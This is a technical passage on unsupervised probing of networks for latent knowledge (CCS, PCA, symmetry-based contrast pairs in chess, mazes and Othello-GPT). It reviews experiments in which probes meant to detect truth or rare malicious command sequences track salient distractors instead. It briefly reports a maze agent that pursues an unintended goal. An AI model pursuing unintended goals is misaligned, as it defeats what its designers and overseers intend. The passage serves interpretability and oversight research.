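The averaged prediction for a pair exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+ > p^-$. Both outputs come from the same weights and the same constant, and the sigmoid always increases, so this happens exactly when

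$$\theta^{\mathsf T} d_i > 0, \qquad d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$$

The label of a pair therefore depends only on the angle between the weights and that pair's difference vector $d_i$.

Suppose there are ten pairs, and their difference vectors lie in three dimensions in general position, meaning that no three of them lie in a common plane through the origin. Picture every possible direction of $\theta$ as a point on a sphere. The directions at right angles to $d_1$ form a great circle, and crossing that circle flips the label of pair 1 and no other. Ten pairs give ten great circles. Any two great circles cross at two points, which makes 90 crossings, and by Euler's formula a sphere with 90 such crossings has 92 regions. Each region is one labelling. A linear probe can therefore produce 92 of the 1,024 labellings, or about 9%. For $N$ pairs in $D$ dimensions the number is

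$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

With ten pairs, this gives 2 labellings in one dimension, 20 in two, 92 in three, 512 in five and all 1,024 in ten.

The consistency term narrows the choice further by favouring weights along which the two members of each pair nearly cancel. Three weights cannot in general achieve this for ten pairs at once, so some of the 92 labellings will have much lower losses than others.

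The restriction may have little effect in a language model, because a layer often has thousands of activations and a dataset may contain only a few hundred pairs. Subtracting the group means makes the difference vectors sum to zero, so a probe cannot label every training question "Yes" or every one "No". With enough dimensions, it can still produce any other labelling. If there are at least twice as many activations as pairs, a probe can generally also make the two members of every pair exactly opposite, which brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

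This problem may be less severe for an agent in a simulator. When there are twice as many pairs as dimensions, a linear probe can produce half of all labellings, and the fraction shrinks quickly as more pairs are added. A researcher can generate thousands of lamp pairs, while a small policy may have only a few hundred activations, so the probe could produce only a small fraction of the labellings. But those labellings are whatever the activations encode linearly, which need not include what the operator wants to know.

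Using clean pairs helps more than using a small network, because $D$ in the formula is the number of dimensions the difference vectors span, regardless of how many activations the network has. Suppose the agent stores the lamp's side along a single direction $m$, and nothing else differs within a pair. Every difference vector then points along $m$ or in the opposite direction, so $D = 1$ and the only labellings left are the correct one and its reverse.

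Now suppose each maze has a red or a blue floor, the same in both episodes of a pair, and the network stores the side slightly differently on each colour. The differences point along $m + c$ on blue floors and along $m - c$ on red ones, or in the opposite directions. A probe can now produce four labellings: the correct one, its reverse, and two that are right on one floor colour and wrong on the other. If $m$ and $c$ are at right angles, a probe that favours directions of high variance will pick the longer of the two. If that is $c$, the probe will be consistent and confident, but its answers will be right only half the time.

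### What selects a feature in practice

Farquhar and colleagues tested the equivalent of the coloured floor in language models. They took film reviews from the IMDb dataset and made the usual two versions of each, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added a random word to the end of both versions, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points on activations from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

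Without the added words, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis (PCA), the cruder variance-based method mentioned earlier, and a clustering method now sorted the reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". CCS gave split results across probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number of these probes distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

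The effect varies between models and datasets. On a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's most prominent direction still followed the correct answer, and the second followed the added word. PCA therefore did well, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the added words, though some CCS probes still picked them up. In the ordinary T5, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance on topics. A probe trained with labels could solve the task, so the information was available but apparently not salient enough for an unsupervised method to find.

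Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets don't have words like "Banana" added at the end. Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, adds no distracting feature and instead compares three reasonable prompts. The first only asks whether an answer is true. The second begins with an instruction to read each question literally and avoid popular myths, and the third attributes the same instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave better accuracy than the plain one, especially for PCA and clustering. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

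Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not be affected by such instructions. That seems too strong, because the instruction may change what the model computes as well as what the probe finds. For example, a model instructed to avoid myths may represent truth more prominently. But the experiment does show that accuracy depends on the choice of instruction, and an operator without labels has no good way to make that choice.

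### How much work the consistency term does

If salience determines which feature a probe finds, a method that selects only for high variance, such as PCA, should do about as well as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual examples more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They also cite Scott Emmons's earlier observation that PCA on the paired differences recovers roughly 97–98% of CCS's performance in the original experiments. Emmons concluded that most of this performance comes from the contrast pairs.

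It doesn't follow that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA on paired differences is partly a test of consistency. Write $a$ and $b$ for the values of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction, after subtracting the group means. The variance that PCA maximises is

$$\text{mean}\,(a - b)^2 = \text{mean}\,a^2 + \text{mean}\,b^2 - 2\,\text{mean}\,ab$$

The squares are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Schouten and Bloem give an equivalent decomposition and credit it to Nora Belrose and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues overstate the contrast between the methods when they describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely.

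PCA and CCS can also differ in accuracy. They did equally well on several datasets when Schouten and Bloem read Llama-2-7b's activations at the answer word, but PCA's accuracy fell sharply on three of them when the activations were read at the full stop that follows.

| Dataset, read at the full stop | PCA | CCS (median of 30 starts) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 98% |
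| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% |

The likely reason is that PCA found a direction with high variance overall. Truth was still represented, since the second-ranked direction reached 97% accuracy on the cities dataset. So a preference for consistency can matter a great deal when the direction with the most variance isn't the contrasted one.

Consistency is nevertheless weak by itself. In their study of the two loss terms, accuracy on IMDb was about 60% with the consistency term alone, against 81% with the confidence term alone. The probes' directions help explain this. Probes trained for consistency alone pointed almost entirely away from the directions of highest variance, while those trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the single most variable direction (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

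The consistency term can favor a direction that does not distinguish the members of a pair. Suppose the members have the values 0.01 and 0.01 along one direction, and 2 and −1.6 along another. The sigmoid turns 0.01 into about 0.5025, so the first direction has a consistency loss of about 0.000025. The second direction, the only one that separates the pair, has a loss of about 0.0024, nearly 100 times as large.

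Schouten and Bloem therefore propose that what matters is relative consistency, meaning how far the members cancel compared with how much they vary. One of their versions minimises the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2)}$$

This ratio is 0 when the members of every pair are exact opposites and 2 when they are identical. In the example it is 2 for the first direction and about 0.02 for the second, so the second now correctly ranks as better. The minimum can be calculated directly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. This version and a closely related one that uses a difference instead of a ratio matched the accuracy of CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable, and generally fell between its best and worst runs where it was erratic.

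The arbitrary-feature objection still applies to the relative version. Reversing the signs of both $a_i$ and $b_i$ in any one pair leaves the ratio unchanged, just as the flip in Theorem 2 leaves the loss unchanged. But the relative version offers a way to notice the problem, because the calculation returns a ranked list of scored directions. If the pairs isolate a single feature, the top score should be much higher than the rest.

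It did on the Amazon reviews. On COPA, a dataset where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the examples with the most extreme values suggested that the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best CCS run. The pleasantness feature occurred naturally in the dataset, and it ranked above the direction that predicted the correct answer.

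Even among accurate probes, CCS does not identify a unique direction. Fabien Roger, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, built several probes with low loss and high accuracy by running CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, excluding the original direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. These probes give mostly correct answers, so they are not arbitrary in the sense of Theorem 1, but they could disagree on new kinds of input, and the loss is little help in deciding which to trust. Roger also found that the loss on new examples was sometimes worse than the 0.2 obtained by always outputting 0.4, a sign that the probes had overfitted their training pairs.

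### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues later tested more methods on more realistic distractions. They compared CCS and PCA with several ways of prompting and with easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labelled examples of a simple task (here, which of two numbers is larger) and then applies it to a harder one. No method dealt reliably with all three kinds of difficulty they designed.

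The most direct test of salience used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the feature was a remark that a professor had reached the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

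Other datasets already contained competing features. One consists of political statements, each labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, every method except combinations of several PCA directions still gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. For news comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness, except a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation, which groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately to suppress distracting features, but it did not appreciably help CCS or PCA with the professor's remark.

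These results fit the salience account, but they don't test it independently. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that political leaning is more salient than correctness, and they infer this from the fact that the methods found it. Schouten and Bloem's evidence is more direct because they measured how closely the probes align with high-variance directions.

Another difficulty is that an operator looking for rare misbehaviour would normally have an unbalanced training set. On the mathematics problems, CCS got worse when every training solution was correct but not when every one was incorrect. The second result is odd given the counting argument, because the correct labelling in that case is "No" to every training question, which is one of the two labellings that mean subtraction rules out.

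A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation, which ignores those sequences, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model. Performance was already low on balanced data. An accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to salient features such as the length of the answer.

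The last difficulty is items that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give the mathematics scores near the extremes and the value judgements scores in the middle. They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

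Here $G$ is the set of scores on mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores on both kinds of item. The quantity approaches 1 when nearly all the variation comes from the mathematics and is 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with probability above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%.

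CCS failed by separating mathematics from politics, which is a salient difference but not the intended one. The prompting method that reuses its own answers failed by classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is not very realistic. Still, the confidence term is a reason to expect problems, because it penalises an output of 0.5 even when the item has no answer.

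They also tried two remedies. The first adds some supervision by training a probe on both the CCS loss for the hard task and an ordinary labelled loss for the easy task. The unsupervised loss is meant to find concepts that matter in the hard data, and the labels are meant to exclude the irrelevant ones. The second combines many probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. They weight each probe either by whether it agrees with the majority so far or by how well it does on the easy labelled task. The second weighting combines both remedies, since it also uses labels.

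Both helped only in some cases. The combinations of PCA directions avoided political leaning on the political statements but did not avoid toxicity on the news comments. Without labels for the hard task, an operator could not tell which of these two situations they were in.

### What might be salient in an agent

All of these experiments used language models, so what would be salient in an agent is conjecture. In a navigation policy, plausible candidates are the agent's position, the time elapsed and its distance from the reward. All three change throughout an episode, and position is useful to the policy at nearly every step. Which side the lamp is on matters only at the junction, and a network could store it in a small part of its activations.

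High variance across an episode is not enough to make CCS find the wrong feature, though, because the probe's output depends on differences within pairs. When two lamp episodes are compared at the same square and the same step, position and elapsed time cancel out. They can interfere only in combination with the lamp's side, as the floor colour did, for instance if the network stores the side differently near the junction.

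Badly matched pairs are a greater risk. Suppose one episode in every pair is a few steps further along than the other. If the lamp's side shifts the activations by 1 unit in one direction and the extra steps shift them by 3 units in another, elapsed time accounts for nine times as much variance in the differences as the lamp does. A probe that favors high-variance directions would learn which episode is further along, and its outputs would be just as consistent and confident as those of a probe that had found the reward. Before training any probe, a researcher can measure how much of the variance in the differences is explained by position, time and distance to the reward, since a simulator records all three.

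## Pairs of states related by symmetry

A symmetry of a game or an environment is a transformation that leaves its rules unchanged. Some symmetries also swap the two possible answers to a question. Applying one to a state gives a second state with the opposite answer, even when nobody knows the answer for either state. Such pairs are the closest thing to negation in an agent's inputs. No published experiment seems to have trained CCS on them, so the following predictions of what it would find are derived rather than tested.

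### Swapping the colours in chess

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, defines the colour swap exactly. The swap reflects the board across its horizontal midline, exchanges the pieces' colours, gives the move to the other player, and adjusts the castling rights and any en passant square to match. Rotating the board by 180 degrees would put the kings on the wrong file for castling. Below, $P$ is the original position and $TP$ is the swapped one.

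"White will win" looks like a claim that the swap reverses, but draws cause the same problem as the empty mazes did, because the claim is then false both before and after the swap. White's expected score works better, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, because the scores for $P$ and $TP$ always add up to 1. If $p(P)$ is the probe's output on the network's activations for $P$, the CCS loss for one pair is

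$$L_{\text{chess}} = \left[p(P) + p(TP) - 1\right]^2 + \min\{p(P),\, p(TP)\}^2$$

The confidence term still penalises 0.5, which is the right answer for a draw, and strong programs draw often. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero drew 72 of 100 games against the conventional engine Stockfish.

Subtracting group means causes less trouble here than it did for the lamp pairs. Every chess pair has one position with White to move and one with Black to move, so the researcher can group positions by whose turn it is. Subtracting each group's mean then removes the information about whose turn it is, much as it removes the final "Yes" or "No" from text. It leaves the expected score largely intact because White wins some positions in both groups.

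### Mirroring the T-maze

In the T-maze, the researcher records an episode $e$ and exchanges left and right in every observation and every past action, which gives the mirrored episode $Me$. The loss for "the reward is on the left" has the same form:

$$L_{\text{maze}} = \left[p(e) + p(Me) - 1\right]^2 + \min\{p(e),\, p(Me)\}^2$$

A coin toss can decide which member of each pair goes into which group, so that both groups contain left and right rewards.

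If the corridor is symmetrical and the agent walks straight down the middle, mirroring the episode is the same as moving the lamp and the reward. Otherwise, mirroring also swaps left and right for everything else, such as a window in the left wall. These extra differences make the pair a less controlled comparison, but the researcher does not need to know which cue the agent relies on, because mirroring reverses the answer even if the window predicts the reward and the lamp does not.

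The researcher should feed the mirrored recording to the network instead of letting the agent walk through a mirrored maze. An agent that has learned to follow the left wall would do the same in the mirrored maze, so the two histories would no longer be mirror images.

### What else reverses

The same transformations reverse many other quantities. The invented values below are for a position where White is a knight ahead but losing, and for an agent partway down the corridor.

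| Quantity | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome for White (win 1, loss −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Material, White minus Black, in pawns | 3 | −3 |
| Mobility, White's available moves minus Black's | −5 | 5 |
| Number of pieces on the board | 20 | 20 |
| Side of the reward (left 1, right −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Heading, degrees to the left | 10 | −10 |
| Position, centimetres left of centre | −4 | 4 |
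| Distance walked, in metres | 6 | 6 |

The constraint does exclude the number of pieces and the distance walked, since neither changes. It can't separate the quantities that reverse, and it can't separate their mixtures either. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ all reverse, then for any weights $w_i$

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i(Tx) = -\sum_i w_i\, g_i(x)$$

For example, the mobility plus twice the material changes from 1 to −1 between the two states. Because the sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, a probe that applies it to any sum that changes sign in this way has zero consistency loss. A subspace of directions therefore satisfies the constraint, instead of a single one.

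This subspace may be large. Suppose a network represents the strength of White's pieces as $a$ and that of Black's as $b$. The swap exchanges the two numbers, so $a + b$ stays the same and $a - b$ changes sign. Every pair of corresponding quantities, one for each player, gives one such reversing direction. If the network represents all these quantities linearly, about half of the directions they span satisfy the constraint.

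Silver and colleagues describe the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played as scoring a position by a weighted sum of handcrafted features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. If each is measured as White's total minus Black's, the final score and all the features lie in the subspace. CCS would choose between them largely by salience, and it seems likely to choose material. A probe that read material would often be right about who is winning. It would fail in positions where a player has given up pieces for a decisive attack, which are where an operator has most to learn from the network.

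A researcher can remove a known competitor by choosing inputs on which it is zero. If material is level in every position, a material probe outputs 0.5 everywhere and the confidence term penalises it. In the maze, the researcher can keep only the moments when the agent is in the middle of the corridor and facing straight ahead. This works for any competitor someone has thought of. For the others, evenly spread scores in the ranked list of directions that Schouten and Bloem compute could be a warning sign, because the scores were more evenly spread on the text datasets where CCS was less reliable. Colour-swapped chess positions would probably resemble those datasets.

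### Boards drawn from the mover's side

So far the network has received white pieces as white and black pieces as black, but many game-playing networks don't. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 chessboard-sized grids that shows the board from the side of the player to move. Separate grids mark that player's pieces and the opponent's, for the current position and the seven before it. A position and its colour swap then differ only in the grid that records the mover's colour. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a newer network that omits this grid, so both members of a pair produce the same board input.

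Identical inputs produce identical activations, so $p(P) = p(TP)$, and the consistency term is zero only if both are 0.5. Adding the confidence term moves the best constant output to 0.4, as before. White's expected score isn't available in such a network, because nothing in the input shows which player is White. AlphaZero's colour grid makes it computable in principle, but computing it is of little use when the rules are the same for both colours.

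The researcher could ask instead whether the player to move will win. The colour swap preserves that answer, so the constraint becomes $f(TP) = f(P)$, and every feature of the newer network satisfies it. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes orienting the board this way as a use of the symmetry between the players. Researchers can't use a symmetry to choose between features once designers have built it into the input.

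In Go, swapping the colours doesn't always reverse the result, because White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a komi of 7 on a small board. With that komi, if Black is 3 points ahead before komi, White wins by 4. After a colour swap, White is 3 points ahead before komi and wins by 10. The board's eight rotations and reflections are exact symmetries, and the same paper uses them to vary its training examples, but they don't change the value, so they provide no contrast.

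### Giving the other side the move

Leaving the pieces where they are and giving the other player the turn produces a new position, $NP$. With a mover-relative input, this swaps the roles of "own" and "opponent", so the network receives a different input. A player who was winning will often still be winning.

The reversal is only approximate, because having the move is worth something. Let $v(P)$ be the value of $P$ for the player to move, from −1 to 1. Passing would give that player $-v(NP)$, and the best move is usually at least as good as passing, so

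$$v(P) + v(NP) \ge 0$$

Chess engines rely on a similar assumption in null-move pruning, a technique for skipping unpromising lines. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the player's position worse. The constraint requires equality, so it fails both when having the move helps and when it hurts. If each player could give checkmate in one move, whoever has the move wins, and the correct probabilities are 1 and 1. In some zugzwang positions, whoever has the move loses, and the correct probabilities are 0 and 0. If the player to move is in check, switching the turn produces an illegal position.

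The material balance reverses exactly, since only the point of view has changed. This operation therefore gives a material probe a lower consistency loss than a perfect probe for the winner, although the researcher wants the winner probe to have the lower loss.

Positions with only one legal move offer an exact alternative. Playing that move does not change who will win, but it passes the turn, so the value for the player to move must change sign. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this relation to test chess engines. Few positions can supply contrast pairs this way, and in many of them the player to move is in check. The material balance for the player to move also still changes sign, unless the forced move is a capture.

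### Engines that break the symmetry

Fluri and colleagues wanted to find errors in programs too strong for people to correct. If two positions must have equal or opposite values and the program's evaluations violate that relation, at least one evaluation is wrong. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. Leela searches possible continuations before it scores a position, and by default it examined 400 search nodes per position.

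Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games and compared each position with its colour swap, with the position after a forced move, or with the position after the engine's recommended move. The fourth check rotated and reflected 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling, so the board's orientation made no difference, and recorded the largest disagreement among the versions of each position. The table gives the share of positions where the scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than each amount.

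| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

The colour swap has by far the lowest failure rate, but this may be weak evidence of what Leela has learned. Leela scores positions from the perspective of the player to move, and if its input follows AlphaZero's layout, the two positions in a pair give it almost the same input. The rotated positions give the network different inputs and are also unlike positions from ordinary games, which probably explains some of their higher failure rate.

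These scores also include search, whereas a probe reads only the network. The runs with a single node, which amounts to no search, are the closest comparison. In those runs, 53.9% of the scores on the recommended-move check differed by more than 0.05, and 3.2% differed by more than 0.5. With 3,200 nodes, the share differing by more than 0.05 fell to 6.5%. Fluri and colleagues give no such breakdown for the colour swap.

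A commenter on the accompanying post, also called *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, objected that Leela might not be superhuman with so little search. The commenter withdrew most of the objection after talking to one of the paper's authors. The dispute matters less for probing, where the question is whether an agent that violates the constraint has the feature at all.

Leela has an estimate of who is winning, since training gave it an output for that purpose, and its consistency failures are errors in that estimate. CCS would still penalize a probe for reproducing those errors. Suppose an agent gives White an expected score of 0.8 in one position and 0.4 after the colour swap, where 0.2 would be consistent. A probe that reads this estimate faithfully has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, while a material probe that outputs 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.04. Leela fails too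 rarely for such cases to affect the average loss much, but in a weaker agent they could determine which feature CCS finds.

Inconsistency is harder to interpret for a feature that has no output of its own, because the network may lack the feature or may compute it badly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. When the board was rotated or reflected, the model's move often did not change to match. The paper concludes that the policy does not use the symmetry, but this does not show whether the network represents who is winning.

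The post says the checks have no direct connection with CCS, because they test behaviour and CCS reads internal states. Fluri and colleagues also start with a known quantity and test whether it obeys the constraint, while CCS assumes the constraint and searches for a quantity that obeys it. The post suggests extracting from a model's internals the variable that governs its decisions, then checking that variable for consistency. If a researcher found the variable with CCS, the check would need a different constraint, since the probe's training would already have favoured variables that satisfy the original one.

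### Mine and yours in Othello-GPT

The best evidence about how a game network represents two opposing sides comes from Othello-GPT, which Chalmers uses as an example. In Othello, players place black and white discs and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the preceding moves, without showing it the board. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while small nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

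In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls this encoding more natural because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

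A short calculation shows why the choice of labels matters. Let $m$ be 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $ms = 1$. A linear probe on $m$ and $s$ alone would need a score $\alpha m + \beta s + \gamma$ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the scores for the two black cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, gives $2\gamma > 0$. Adding those for the two white cases gives $2\gamma < 0$, so no such probe exists. For the same reason, there is no linear probe for "White will win" in a network that represents only whose turn it is and whether the mover is winning.

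Later measurements agree. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found linear probe accuracies of 0.745 for black and white labels and 0.986 for relative labels. The relative probe also achieved 92% of the possible improvement over a baseline that assumes discs never flip, so the network does track the flips. But not every network encodes the board from the mover's viewpoint. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) fitted linear probes for absolute colours to chess networks that take move lists as input, and reached accuracies comparable to those of earlier side-relative probes. A researcher has to find out which encoding a network uses before choosing a symmetry.

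Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. When they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

All these probes were supervised. Both teams computed the true board from the rules and trained their probes on it. Their results therefore show that a reversing feature can exist in a network whose input contains no sentences, but not that a consistency constraint would find it. The colour swap also can't be applied to Othello-GPT's input, because the input lists only the squares played and Black always starts.

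Successive turns could supply pairs instead. When the turn passes, a disc that stays unflipped changes from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, while a disc that has just flipped was "yours" for the player who moved and is "yours" for the next player. One could therefore collect pairs in which a chosen square is occupied and doesn't flip. Most other occupied squares would also reverse, so their directions would satisfy the constraint almost as well, failing only when their discs occasionally flip. Selecting the pairs requires the true board, which also provides the labels. Like the T-maze, this would test CCS where the answers are known, and it would take little effort because the trained network is public.

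## Pairs made by editing the environment or comparing courses of action

A symmetry reverses many quantities at once, so a probe could pick up any of them. In a simulator, a researcher can instead change a single fact and leave the rest unchanged. Pairs can also come from agents that plan ahead, because their search ranks some courses of action above others. Researchers have used both kinds of pair to find directions in an agent's activations, but the studies below did not use CCS.

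### Changing one fact in a simulator

The researcher saves the simulator's state, runs the agent's network on it and records the activations. They then reload the state, change one fact and run the network again. Everything else, including the random numbers, is identical, so any difference in the activations comes from that fact or its consequences. In a T-maze, for example, moving only the lamp and the reward doesn't change the agent's heading or its position in the corridor, whereas mirroring the whole episode reverses both.

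*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) did this with an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, which it sees as a small image. The agent came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), which studies agents that competently pursue unintended goals. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to that corner.

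Mini and colleagues placed the agent at its starting square and calculated what they call a cheese vector:

$$v = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{same maze without cheese})$$

Here $h$ is the list of 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network. They then subtracted $v$ from the activations as the agent chose its moves. In each of 100 mazes, they looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Subtracting $v$ made a move towards the cheese much less likely. Adding $v$ had no effect, perhaps because the network already represents the cheese and strengthening that representation changes nothing.

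Subtracting the vector often changed behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese, though not in every maze. This shows that the network uses the direction. Mini and colleagues describe their subject as the network's goals, but because the effect resembles that of removing the cheese, the subtraction seems to remove the information that cheese is present rather than a general attraction to cheese.

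In the examples inspected, a cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position; this was not measured systematically. The vector therefore represents cheese at a particular location rather than the presence of cheese anywhere in the maze. Another experiment supports this. At the same layer, 11 of the network's 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, are most active near the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

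### Whoever edits the fact knows its value

To compute the cheese vector, the researcher has to know which maze contains the cheese. The researcher already has this label from placing the cheese, and so can use an ordinary supervised probe, as with the lamp in the T-maze.

The main objection to using simulator edits for CCS is that a researcher who sets a fact to a chosen value already knows the answer. CCS is useful when somebody knows that two answers are opposite but not what they are, as with the colour swap in chess. A researcher could have the program flip the reward's side and discard the record, but this would only throw away useful information.

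Some physical actions reverse an unknown fact. An operator who presses a push-button light switch outside a closed room turns the light on or off without learning which. If a robot in the room can see the light, the moments before and after the press form a contrast pair. But such cases are rare, and the operator has to trust that the bulb works.

One advantage of simulator edits over symmetries is that they can link many inputs together. For example, a maze with no cheese can be paired with each of 24 copies that have cheese on different squares. Adding cheese always reverses the answer to "Is there cheese?", so every copy must have the opposite value to the original maze. If only two values are allowed, the correct labelling of the 25 inputs and its reverse are the only ones that satisfy this constraint. This largely answers the arbitrary-feature objection for those inputs.

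A small example shows how the linking affects a linear probe. Suppose cheese on square A raises one activation from 0 to 2, and cheese on square B raises another from 0 to 2. A probe that adds the two activations and subtracts 1 gives about 0.73 for either maze with cheese and 0.27 for the empty one, so the outputs in each pair add up to 1. If we reverse the weight for square B, so that cheese there counts as an absence of cheese, the probe gives 0.05 for that maze and still 0.27 for the empty one. These add up to 0.32, which the consistency term penalises heavily.

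But the stronger constraint depends on the researcher already knowing more about the answers. If they know how every input's answer relates to every other's, only two labellings are possible, and one labelled example supplies the missing bit by showing which is correct. In general, each separate group of linked inputs leaves one bit unknown, so the edits that leave the fewest arbitrary labellings also leave CCS the least to discover.

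An operator who wants to know what the agent represents doesn't need an unsupervised method, even though labels describe the world rather than the agent's representation of it. The researcher can train a labelled probe on episodes where the agent's behaviour suggests that it has the fact right, such as those where it walks straight to the reward, and then apply the probe to episodes where the agent may be mistaken.

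### Edits that change something nobody has named

A better reply is that the edit and the thing it changes inside the agent need not be the same. Mini and colleagues made a second vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze and comparing the activations with those for the original maze. They call these two mazes a "contrast pair", citing Burns and colleagues. Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give to the corner and that the vector raises it. The researchers knew which walls they had moved, but they had no label for that priority. (Subtracting this vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, so the two mazes don't behave like a statement and its negation.)

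Work on disentanglement partly answers whether a method could discover such quantities from many edits without being told what each edit changed. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that suitable pairs can guarantee the recovery of independent factors, which unpaired data cannot. In its setting, $d$ independent factors generate an image. A second image keeps some of the factors and draws new values for the other $k$. The learner sees both images and knows $k$, but not which factors changed.

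With unlimited data, every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs and obeys the same assumptions recovers the true factors, except for their order and the scale on which each is measured. The assumptions are that

- the factors vary continuously and independently,
- the observation determines all the factors, through a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse,
- for every factor, two randomly chosen pairs can have that factor, and no other, unchanged in both.

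The last condition requires about half the factors to change at once. Each pair leaves $d-k$ factors unchanged, so two pairs have at least $d-2k$ unchanged factors in common, and this minimum can't be more than one. With ten factors, $k$ must be at least five. Read literally, the theorem doesn't cover edits to a single fact when there are more than three factors. In the experiments, however, the method worked better when fewer factors changed.

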